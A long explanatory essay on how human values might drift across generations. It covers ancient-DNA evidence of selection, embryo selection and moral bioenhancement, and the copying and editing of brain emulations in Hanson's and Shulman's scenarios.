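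Several scores linked to behaviour also changed. Over ten thousand years, the average score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63, while the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74. The first two rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues checked the schooling result by weighting the variants with East Asian data, where errors caused by European ancestry should not recur. They found the same trend, though family data gave weaker support.

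It is much harder to say what selection was favouring. None of the scores measures what people ultimately care about. The surveys behind them covered people in industrial societies, and for most of the ten thousand years nobody went to school or took an intelligence test. Many of the variants that raise the schooling score also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the schooling score as a side effect. Variants linked to behaviour or mental health were also not unusually common among the strongest signals, unlike variants linked to immunity. Akbari and colleagues think selection on the brain involved too many variants, each with too small an effect, for most of them to stand out.

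The results are better evidence of how long selection keeps its direction. The score for schooling fell in twentieth-century Iceland about 16 times as fast as it rose over ten thousand years in West Eurasia. The comparison is rough because the two studies built their scores differently, but at that rate the Icelandic decline would cancel the whole earlier rise in little more than 600 years. Kong and colleagues left open whether the trend would last for centuries or prove temporary. They noted that the effect of these variants on family size would change in a different social and economic environment.

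Akbari and colleagues found clearer reversals in single genes. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies rose from near zero to about 9% of gene copies between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. They argue that such reversals must have been common. If selection this strong had favored the same variants for tens of thousands of years, many variants would be universal in one part of the world and absent in another, but very few are.

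Most of this evidence comes from one part of the world. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas and found 31 strong signals of selection. Because they had fewer people in each region, they could expect to detect only the larger effects.

### Why parental care persists

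Some dispositions have lasted far longer than any of these trends. Mammals have fed their young on milk for well over 100 million years, long enough for even a tiny steady pressure against the habit to have removed it. Such traits last mainly because of stabilising selection, which favours individuals near some best value of a trait. Mothers who care too little lose their young, while those who exhaust themselves for one litter may not live to raise another. Those in between leave the most descendants, so parents are, on average, no more or less caring than the population as a whole. In the breeder's equation, S is then zero and so is R, however heritable the trait is and however much time passes.

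Fur farming has not removed parental care from foxes. In a study described in the report on fur animals, farmed Arctic foxes kept in semi-natural enclosures for two breeding seasons showed the full range of their species' parental behaviour. This is what we would expect under stabilising selection, because farmers also need vixens that raise their pups. But it is weak evidence of such selection, since the behaviour might have lasted a few dozen generations without it.

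Stabilising selection protects a trait only while the trait's best value stays the same. If new conditions change that value, individuals on one side of the average leave more descendants, and the population average shifts. Akbari and colleagues, using earlier theoretical work, estimate that this shift takes about 100 generations, or roughly 3,000 years. The average then stays near the new best value, while individual variants continue to spread or disappear over tens of thousands of generations. Selection has long maintained parental care, but it could therefore weaken that care within a few thousand years if children no longer needed loving parents. For example, if machines raised every child equally well, people who felt little for their children would lose none through neglect and might have more.

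Hanson asked his critics to name something that would limit value drift in human descendants but not in AI successors. Stabilising selection is a plausible candidate, because AI successors would have no evolved attachment to children for it to preserve. But it preserves only what helps people leave descendants, regardless of which values they would endorse on reflection. It might preserve love of one's children, and perhaps loyalty to friends who help in hard times, but concern for distant strangers has no such obvious protection. It also doesn't prevent new values from joining the old ones. Humans care about justice and music, even though our distant ancestors were fish and offspring never differed much from their parents.

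This protection also depends on people continuing to have children roughly as they do now. Parents who chose among embryos could create a much larger selection differential than Iceland's, and minds that spread as digital copies would not need parental care.

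## Enhancing intelligence and moral character

Some fertility clinics already let parents choose among embryos by their genes, and philosophers have argued for nearly two decades about treatments that would make people more altruistic. Unlike natural selection, both involve people deliberately trying to enhance a chosen trait, so the choices of parents and doctors could carry some present values forward even as human nature changes.

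### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and can test a few cells from each embryo before implanting one. A company then calculates each embryo's polygenic scores. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists educational attainment, height and skin tone among the traits that can be scored. Professional societies have warned that the method is not ready for clinics, but Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects its use to grow anyway because parents want children with desirable traits.

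The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the gain from choosing an embryo by polygenic score depends on how much one couple's embryos differ and how well the score predicts those differences. The standard deviation of scores among siblings is about 71% of the population's. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 population standard deviations. One such choice could change a child's score for schooling as much as the decline in Iceland would change the population's average in roughly a thousand years.

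Intelligence would rise by much less than the score. In 2026 a company that sells a score for intelligence reported that the score correlated at about 0.45 with underlying ability between siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, the best of ten embryos would gain 1.09 × 0.45 × 15, or about 7 points, and the best of five would gain between 5 and 6. But the company kept its method secret, so outsiders cannot check the score's accuracy. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry.

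Other estimates are lower. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* points out that scores for cognitive traits owe part of their apparent accuracy to differences between families. Those differences do not help parents choose between their own embryos. Emily Merchant says in a UC Davis article that the latest score for schooling explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. At 5%, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would increase schooling by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

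Many embryos also never become children. *Embryo selection*, an analysis based on the genetic scores available in 2016, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points. When it modelled failed implantations, miscarriages and other losses in two groups of real patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If losses reduced today's figure of 7 points in the same proportion, the gain would be 1 or 2 points.

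Parents must also weigh intelligence against health, because the embryo that scores best on one will rarely score best on the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes indexes that rank embryos by overall health. In its test of one index on twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years of healthy life. A couple who gave up some of those years for a few IQ points would be acting on a judgement about what makes a life go well.

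### Does greater intelligence change what people want?

Greater intelligence helps people get what they want, but it could also change what they want. The evidence on cooperation fits the first effect better. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had the members of each group play a repeated game. A player gains by cheating once, but both players do better if they keep cooperating. The high-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more. The effect was strong when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss, so the high scorers may simply have seen that cooperating served their own interests. The researchers could not assign intelligence at random, so another difference between the groups might explain part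 of the result.

The evidence linking intelligence to moral views is only correlational. Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale studied about 7,000 people born in Britain in 1970 for *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008). Those with higher test scores at age ten tended to hold more antiracist and socially liberal views at thirty, and their education explained part of the link. They may have reasoned their way to these views or absorbed them at university. If they absorbed them, equally bright people in a different century would have picked up different views.

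Comparisons between siblings are better evidence of causation because siblings inherit their parents' genetic variants at random. In the company's British data, siblings with higher intelligence scores got more schooling and reported more satisfying friendships, but they were not measurably happier. The data do not show whether the higher-scoring siblings valued schooling or friendship more.

Intelligence could change people's ends more deeply by helping them reflect. A man who sees that his prejudice rests on a false belief may give it up, and he would probably regard the change as a correction. But Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that understanding is not enough, because a person can know that racism is false and still react to strangers with fear or dislike.

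### The case for stronger altruism

In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas defined moral enhancement as causing ourselves to have morally better motives. Persson and Savulescu think humanity urgently needs it. They start from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, but terrorists who released a modified strain in every major airport could kill as many people as the programme saved, in much less time.

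Advanced technology gives this destructive power to more and more people, and in a population of billions some will want to use it. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think the altruism and sense of justice people inherited from that time extend mostly to their own group. Moral education has improved people only slightly since Confucius and Socrates. Altruism and the sense of justice seem to have a biological basis, because identical twins resemble each other in both and women appear to be more altruistic than men on average. Biomedical treatment might therefore strengthen them.

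Persson and Savulescu admit that such treatments are not imminent, and would accept cognitive means if those were enough. They also say that if people's motives don't change, faster scientific progress is worse in one respect, because it spreads the means of mass killing. A programme to raise intelligence alone could add to that danger.

To stop a lone killer, moral enhancement would have to reach everyone who might become one. But if the aim is for ordinary people to care more about distant strangers and later generations, even partial uptake would help. This second aim matters more for value drift. Deliberate enhancement might be one way to preserve concern for strangers, since stabilising selection does not obviously protect it.

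### The freedom to do wrong

The philosopher John Harris doubts that such treatments would be moral enhancement at all. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. He thinks freedom includes being able to know the good and still not do it, and he cites John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God made humans able to stand but free to fall. Harris fears that a treatment acting directly on the emotions would take away that freedom.

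Persson and Savulescu reply that the treatment leaves people free whether or not causes fully determine their choices. If causes do, and people can be free anyway, the treatment only makes people do what they think is good more often, as a virtuous person already does. If people are free only when causes do not fully determine their choices, then no treatment can fully determine those choices either. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas's reply to Harris, adds that people may have the capacity to be moral but fail to use it because of temptation, so weakening the temptation would help them use it.

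This reply applies best to people who take the treatment willingly. A woman who believes she should give to charity, but keeps spending the money on herself, would welcome more sympathy for the poor. The reply applies less well to people who never wanted to be more altruistic.

The dispute then moved to a thought experiment called the God Machine, a computer that monitors every mind and changes a person's decision whenever he is about to commit murder, torture or rape. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that people who never form such intentions would act as freely as before. Harris had compared a person under such control to a man in a room who does not know that the door is locked, and so is not free to leave. They reply that if the man wants to stay, he still stays freely. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that losing an option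 harms even someone who never tries to use it. Seriously ill people sometimes hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If the machine secretly swapped the pills for sugar, Harris argues, it would take away part of their freedom, even if they never tried to take them.

Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine is not moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives, but they still think it would make the world better. Harris sees this as a retreat. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wanted enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody caused a catastrophe, and said it should be compulsory if safe.

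For the long-run future, the difference between changing people's motives and preventing harmful acts matters more than who retreated. Under the God Machine, people could grow crueller every century without committing more murders, and their values would become alien while their behaviour looked decent. Stronger sympathy would affect the values themselves, including those that people pass on to their children.

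### What drugs and hormones have done

Researchers have tested how a few substances affect moral behaviour, though only for short periods. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior*, gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. The volunteers became less willing to approve of injuring one person to save several, mainly in dilemmas where the harm was direct and emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

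The second result complicates the case for the drug, because Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice. A player who refuses an unfair offer gives up money to punish the person who made it, which is one way people enforce fairness. Citalopram therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to do harm but less willing to punish injustice.

The drug may not have increased concern for victims. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between keeping money and sparing themselves or a stranger electric shocks. Citalopram made the volunteers give up more money to prevent shocks,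 both to themselves and to the stranger. A general dislike of harm explains this result at least as well as greater altruism does.

Harris and Sarah Chan worried that a dislike of harming others could do harm. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane, would have acted if he had felt it. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the experiment used only hypothetical dilemmas with innocent victims, about which people often disagree, whereas almost everyone thinks Schuringa was right. The reply is fair, but it also means that the experiment shows little about how citalopram would affect moral conduct outside the laboratory.

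The hormone oxytocin has a longer and more troubled record. Researchers usually test it with the trust game, in which one player can send money to another. The experimenter multiplies the sum, and the second player decides how much to return. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that people sent more after inhaling oxytocin. By 2015, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a review had counted six studies that failed to replicate the finding.

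The senior member of Kosfeld's team, Carolyn Declerck and others published a much larger test in 2020. *Oxytocin and Trust* recounts that they gave 677 men in Germany and Belgium a nasal spray of oxytocin or salt water. The team expected oxytocin to increase trust most in the men who sat at a table with other participants before the game, but it had no effect on those men's trust. The team concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust no longer held. An unplanned analysis suggested that the hormone might still increase trust in distrustful men who had met nobody beforehand.

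Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested that suggestion in a newer trial, *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They recruited 359 low-trusting men, kept them completely anonymous and registered their plan in advance. Oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by roughly 15%. This is much better evidence than the original experiment, but three members of the 2020 team also worked on this trial, so an independent replication would be valuable.

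Even a reliable effect on trust would not show that oxytocin changes values. A participant may send more money because he cares about the other player or because he expects to get more back. These experiments also measured people only while the substance was active, so they provide no evidence of a lasting change in what anyone cares about. The ethical debate has now spread to psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for a review of the arguments, notes that these drugs also face the old objection that people disagree about what would count as moral improvement.

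### Agar's objection and the reversal test

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond anything now possible for humans. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, summarises the case Agar made in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Agar argues that people value achievements they can understand and take part in. A radically enhanced person might be bored by everything she did before the change and lose interest in the memories and projects that made up her life. For example, a violinist with vastly better hearing might find that the sonatas she once loved sound like nursery rhymes, and she might come to love music that no human can follow. Agar thinks she should decide whether to undergo the enhancement based on what she values now, not on what she would value afterwards.

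Brennan answers that people could reach radical enhancement through many moderate steps spread over generations. To avoid suddenly changing anyone's identity, he would make some enhancements before birth or in infancy, when a child has not yet formed firm values. Embryo selection is one method that fits this plan. If it raised the IQ of every couple's children by 7 points in each of ten generations, and the scores used to select embryos stayed accurate, the average would rise by 70 points.

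Brennan's plan protects each individual from the break that Agar describes, but it does not stop values from changing between generations. The violinist's great-grandchildren would never have loved her sonatas, so they would not feel a loss, but from her point of view, nobody would be left who cared about the music. According to an essay in The Conversation, the most enhanced people will eventually become one or more new species, alongside holdouts who call themselves the "real humans". Those holdouts might be the only people who still cared about her music.

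Resistance to such changes may come partly from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). When someone thinks it would be bad to raise a trait, we ask whether it would also be bad to lower it. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is at or near the best one, and they need a reason to believe that. Without a reason, we should suspect status quo bias.

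People might object to increasing empathy, the ability to imagine vividly what another person feels, because more of it would exhaust nurses and make judges too lenient. But less of it would presumably make people more callous, so the objectors must explain why today's average is about right. Evolution tuned empathy for leaving descendants in small groups, and Persson and Savulescu's central complaint is that we no longer live in such groups, so an appeal to evolution does not explain why the average would be right now. The costs and risks of changing anything are good reasons for small trials, but they do not show that the present level is best.

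Bostrom and Ord also offered a second version of the test, which deals with the downsides of change. Suppose average empathy is 100 and a pollutant is about to lower it to 90. Doctors give everyone a treatment that permanently raises empathy by 10 points, which keeps the average at 100. Years later the pollutant disappears, and the average rises to 110. If the objector would want doctors to bring it back down to 100, she has to explain what is wrong with 110. Otherwise, she can hardly claim that 100 was the best level.

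The test is much weaker against Agar's argument, because he is defending things people value for their own sake. A mother may not want to love her children less, or to love them so much more that she stops caring about anyone else's. If asked why the present balance is right, she can answer that it is the one she believes in. A change in either direction would be a loss by her own values, so opposing both is no sign of bias. The test can show that she has no good reason to keep human memory or empathy at its present level if she wants those abilities mainly for what they help her do, but it cannot show that she should be willing to care about different things.

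### What designers would pass on

An enhancement preserves people's values if it helps them achieve their existing goals or act more in line with what they already approve of. Good health and a modest gain in intelligence mostly do this, and so would making someone more sympathetic if she already wants to be kinder. But the same increase in sympathy would transform the values of someone who believes in helping those close to him first. Persson and Savulescu accept that a stronger sense of justice would weaken family ties to the extent that those ties produce nepotism, and they call this an improvement. A father who believes he should favour his own children would call it a loss, though he might change his mind after careful thought. Radical enhancement poses the greatest risk to people's values because it could remove their interest in nearly everything they used to care about.

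Embryo selection changes nobody's existing values, so the question is whether children will share their parents' values. Natural selection does nothing to ensure that they will. In Iceland it made genetic variants linked to schooling rarer, though most parents there presumably wanted educated children. Parents who cared about education could reverse that decline in a single generation by choosing among their embryos. They could also favour traits that do not aid survival, if geneticists learned to predict them. Because the embryos would be their own, the child would still inherit the rest of human nature, including whatever makes people capable of love and enjoyment. Embryo selection therefore gives human descendants some protection against becoming alien, whatever the environment rewards.

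But the protection is only partial. Companies sell scores for health and intelligence because researchers have measured those traits in large numbers of people. So parents who care most about kindness can't yet select for it. Parents may also choose traits that help their child get ahead of others, even if they would prefer that no parent did this. The children will then choose for the next generation by their own values, which may already differ from their parents'.

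Designers would pass on their faults as well. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) argues against Persson and Savulescu that if people are bad enough to need moral enhancement, the people who write the rules for it will share those defects. A slaveholding society with these tools might have selected for obedience in the children of slaves, and it would have passed on its values just as effectively.

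## Brain emulations that can be copied and edited

Copying a brain emulation would immediately produce a second adult with the same memories, habits and values as the first. Heredity and upbringing have never passed on values so exactly. Parents who choose among embryos can shift a trait only modestly, and must then wait years to find out what their child values. But an emulation's owner could also edit its mind far more freely than any breeder or doctor could.

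### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how researchers would build a brain emulation. They first record the activity of as many neurons as possible in the living brain, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how each neuron behaves. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Programmers then write equations for the neurons and their connections, adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and run the model in a simulated or robotic body.

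Zanichelli and colleagues call such a model an emulation only if its behaviour has the same internal causes as the original brain's. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing. An emulation should also preserve values more fully than the diary does, because it would contain whatever made the diarist care about her friends, including parts she never noticed and so couldn't write about.

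No one is close to emulating a human brain. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains and scanned the whole brains of several larval zebrafish. They have built models of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, that reproduce some of its behaviour. But no team has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Computers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though only with much simplified neurons, so the main shortage is now data.

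The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 for larval zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion.

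The first brain emulations good enough to sell might still preserve a person's values poorly. Today's brain models mostly leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The citalopram experiments suggest these chemicals affect how people weigh harm to others. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected emulations that got such details badly wrong to go mad or attempt suicide. A subtler fault might escape notice. For example, an employer who tested an emulated lawyer on contracts would not find out that she no longer missed her sister.

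### Hanson's society of copies

Hanson wrote that essay to work out what would happen if emulation arrived before AI with human abilities. He imagined someone offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, and if it could earn enough to pay for its own hardware. The same reasoning would apply to each further copy, until lawyers' wages fell to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Most lawyers might refuse such a life, but wages would still fall because a few willing lawyers could supply the whole market. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

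In the Gizmodo interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson split an em's wage into three parts: the cost of hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardware costs $1 an hour, a career lasts 100,000 hours, and training a lawyer costs $1 million. Ten copies would each have to earn back $100,000, adding $1 an hour to the wage, but with a million copies training would add almost nothing.

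*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the resulting society in detail. Most wages go to about a thousand "clans", each containing all the copies of one human. Nearly all wages fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em, and ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. "Spurs", copies that end or retire after a short task, do most of the work. Ems are poor but comfortable, since they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds and need never feel hunger or sickness. Hanson expects them to be unusually diligent and agreeable, and often married and religious. Ordinary humans retire and live on their investments.

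Only some of this follows from the ability to copy minds cheaply.

| Feature | What cheap copying contributes | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Few originals, many copies | One excellent worker can fill any number of jobs | Employers can tell who is best, and no law stops them from copying that person |
| Wages near running costs | The supply of workers grows as fast as factories make computers | Some capable ems accept low wages, and ems cannot agree to limit copying |
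| Long working hours | People who like to work can multiply quickly | Extra hours add to output, and low pay leaves little room for leisure |
| High speeds | Almost nothing, since speed depends on hardware | Running costs rise only in proportion to speed |
| Short-lived copies | A fresh worker for each task costs little | Many ems regard deletion as forgetting a few hours |
| Recognisably human minds | Nothing | Programmers find few useful edits, and AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive |

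The assumptions in the last row matter most for values. If programmers found many profitable edits, competition would favour edited minds, and there would be less reason to expect familiar marriages and friendships. Bayesian Investor points out in a review that fairly small changes to Hanson's assumptions about editing would lead to a different scenario that is harder to analyse. Hanson's order of events also looks doubtful now that AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. The em society is therefore more useful as a test of what copying could do to human values than as a forecast.

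Hanson told the podcaster Wright in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens* that strong global coordination could also prevent it. Without that coordination, he thinks poverty makes ems easy to predict, because knowing what poor creatures must do to survive is enough to know what they will do, whereas predicting rich creatures requires knowing what they want. Even if ems sincerely held the human values they inherited, they could have almost nothing left to spend on shaping their world to fit them.

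The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objected that Hanson draws too many lessons from typical humans. He argued that if employers select only a few people to copy, they will choose the most robot-like workaholics they can find. That would make ems stranger than the married, churchgoing ones Hanson describes, though each would still be a copy of a human who had once lived.

### How fast copying could select values

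Suppose that people devoted to work make up 1% of ems, and that they copy themselves 10% faster in each period than everyone else. Their odds, meaning the number of work-devoted ems for every other em, start at 1 to 99 and multiply by 1.1 each period. To reach 99 to 1, the odds must grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801:

periods needed = log 9,801 ÷ log 1.1 ≈ 96.4

The work-devoted type therefore passes 99% in the 97th period.

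| Periods | Share of work-devoted ems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 97 | 99% |

If the advantage were 1% instead of 10%, the same change would take 924 periods.

The change could take millennia or hours, depending on the length of a period. With human generations of 25 years, 97 periods would last about 2,400 years. If ems made copies once a month, 97 periods would take about eight years. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a day in 86 seconds, so a population of such ems that copied itself once per subjective day could go through all 97 periods in under two and a half hours. Factories could not build new computers that fast, but an owner can delete one em and load another onto the same machine.

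Copying also makes each round of selection more effective. A copied em starts with everything the original had, including what she learned yesterday, so heritability in the breeder's equation is effectively 100%, compared with 40% in the patience example.

But selection can spread only values that some em already has. The calculation ends with a population as devoted to work as 1% of the originals were. By most people's present standards, such a world might be a sad loss of variety, but everyone in it would have values that a human once held. Hanson recognized this limit in 1994. He expected the few initial uploads with the most extreme values to dominate quickly, after which values could change only as fast as people change with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

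Hanson also described ways to speed up this later stage. Investors who lent money for copies would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values. Somebody might use the software equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and retry from the same starting point until it worked. He did not recommend this, but he thought someone would use such methods if they worked. These methods are much more alarming than the 97 periods, because they could create values that no original ever had.

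Not every value would be at risk. Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that earn the most over the long run and to remove "frills" that don't earn back their cost. Lineages reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and so eventually would those that made copies just for the pleasure of having them. But a value that doesn't reduce earnings could last much longer than it would in animals, where mutations gradually erode traits that selection doesn't maintain. If a lawyer loves Schubert, her millionth copy will too, and the love will survive as long as listening doesn't lose her work. Copying would also preserve love for children without the continued selection for parental care that maintains it in animals. Hanson thought this love might be the hardest value to change in uploads, even though raising new children would rarely be profitable.

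### Calendar years and lived years

Hanson expects ems to run at about a thousand times human speed, for two reasons. Much slower ems would have to retrain several times in a career, because their economy would double every few weeks or months. Much faster ems would struggle to talk across a city. A signal takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to an em running at a thousand times human speed, and longer delays would make conversation awkward.

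At that speed, a million lived years pass in a thousand calendar years. Hanson thinks lived years are what count. He wrote in 1994 that fast uploads will tell history from their own point of view, and that history "cares little about how many times the earth spins". If he is right, someone who accepts that her descendants will be strange in a million years has no reason to be more upset if ems become equally strange by about the year 3000.

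His view works well for the question of how much good the future contains. He told Wright that a minute of em experience takes about the same resources at any speed within a wide range. A million lived years would then use the same resources, and contain the same amount of life, whether they took a thousand calendar years or a million. If human values lasted for a million lived years and then disappeared, a fast civilisation and a slow one would have had the same amount of life worth living by our standard.

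Calendar time matters more for who can respond to a change in em values. Ems would live through 40,000 years of history in the 40 years a biological human had left. By the time she could object to a change, let alone persuade the ems to reverse it, they would probably have lived with it for thousands of years and come to see it as normal. Fast ems who shared her values could respond in time, so much would depend on who had been copied.

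Lived time is also a poor guide to how much values will change. In his 2023 argument, Hanson assumes that values change at rates that roughly track economic growth. If the em economy doubled every month, an em running a thousand times faster than a human would live through about 83 years per doubling, so it would experience slower growth than we do now, when doubling takes 15 years. In one calendar year the em economy would double twelve times, which would take ours 180 years. By Hanson's assumption, that year should bring roughly 180 years' worth of value change at today's pace, even though the ems would live through a thousand years.

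A million years is also far longer than Hanson forecast. He expects the em era to last only a year or two, which ems would experience as one to two thousand years, before something else replaces it. He thinks an em's mind would lose flexibility with experience, as old brains do, and puts its useful career at perhaps a century of experienced time (Klein 2016, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*). A million years of work would therefore take an em's clan about ten thousand successive careers, and no single em could carry its values through all of them.

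Those careers would not necessarily add up to any drift, because experience contributes to drift only if later minds inherit it. A million spurs that each work for an hour gain 114 years of experience between them, but if their owner deletes each one and starts the next from the same saved file, the last spur has the same values as the first. Drift depends on how much unbroken experience a mind has had since it was last restored from a saved file, and on any selection or editing of those files.

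### Copy clans that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour clans that use saved files in this way. He called them superorganisms, meaning groups of ems ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, like bees in a hive. Such a clan might save an em when she was most rested and alert. For each short task, it would run a copy from that saved file, delete the copy when the task was done, and use the hardware for another fresh copy. Shulman estimated that this could multiply output several times over, because no copy would work tired or bored.

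The same procedure could preserve values. The clan could give copies thorough psychological tests, stage situations that tempted them to betray it, and inspect their software directly. It could then save a version whose loyalties it knew and restore that version repeatedly. Copies might change as they had different experiences, so each would agree in advance to be deleted before its values had time to diverge.

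Agreeing to this would take an unusual attitude to death, but some people already have something close to it. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Hanson had suggested that some uploads would see deletion as no worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country. Employers would need only a few such people, because each could be copied without limit.

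Shulman thought superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. He imagined two powers that could each destroy the other by attacking first, but would lose 90% of their own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved files, so it might attack.

Hanson disputed much of this in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubted that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it and store them unchanged. He also argued that copies that last for an hour learn very little, and that the lessons copies learn in different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind. In his view, contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same cooperation more cheaply, and values tend to be well integrated within one brain or a small team but much less so across a nation.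 He concluded that em organisations might, at most, be somewhat larger than ours.

His objection about learning points to a drawback of exact preservation. A lawyer restored from a file saved a century ago would have her old values but know nothing of the law made since. Her clan would have to retrain her from time to time, and the training might change what she cared about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of training shifts her concern for strangers by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for the clan's tests to detect. If employers preferred less sympathetic lawyers and every shift went the same way, a thousand rounds would move her 10 standard deviations. Shifts in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.3.

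But the clan could compare each new version with the original file as well as with the version before it, so a drift of ten standard deviations would be easy to see. The clan could even restart the original, explain what had happened, and ask whether she approved of the person she had become. No human family has been able to do this with an ancestor. The clan might not want to, though, because the ems in charge would already have the newer values.

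Shulman saw that copying could lead to rapid drift as well as to exact preservation. In a competitive market, a small gain in productivity could let one clan expand enormously, while a clan that fell behind could no longer pay for its hardware. Each clan would therefore be under pressure to try edits that raised output, even at some risk of madness or changed values. In time the population might contain little that earlier humans or ems would have valued. Exact preservation is also dangerous, because police and officials restored from the same file every day could enforce a tyranny for ever. Shulman recommended choosing, testing and shaping the first ems carefully so that benevolent values would have a head start.

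None of this depends on the copied mind being human. In a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to any intelligent program that its owners can copy. The values of AI successors could drift or stay fixed by the same methods. From our point of view, an em's advantage is that its first saved file contains a human mind.

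### When an edited emulation stops being closer to us

A faithful emulation starts with one person's values, including those that nobody could write down. An AI trained from scratch has to acquire human values some other way, if it acquires them at all. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an emulation would in a sense be aligned or mostly aligned AI. But it warns that an uploaded person who thought very fast and modified herself would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Having human values also doesn't guarantee that an emulation would be good for other people. Most people might prefer a future run by a kind AI to one run by an emulation of a cruel man.

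The number of altered neurons would be a poor measure of how much an edited em differed from its original. Replacing the whole visual system with a camera and new software would change a vast number of connections but could leave the em's loves and loyalties intact. A much smaller change to the systems behind attachment could leave it unable to care about anyone. A mouse experiment also suggests that some changes to the wiring matter less than their number implies. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, yet the animals' memories survived.

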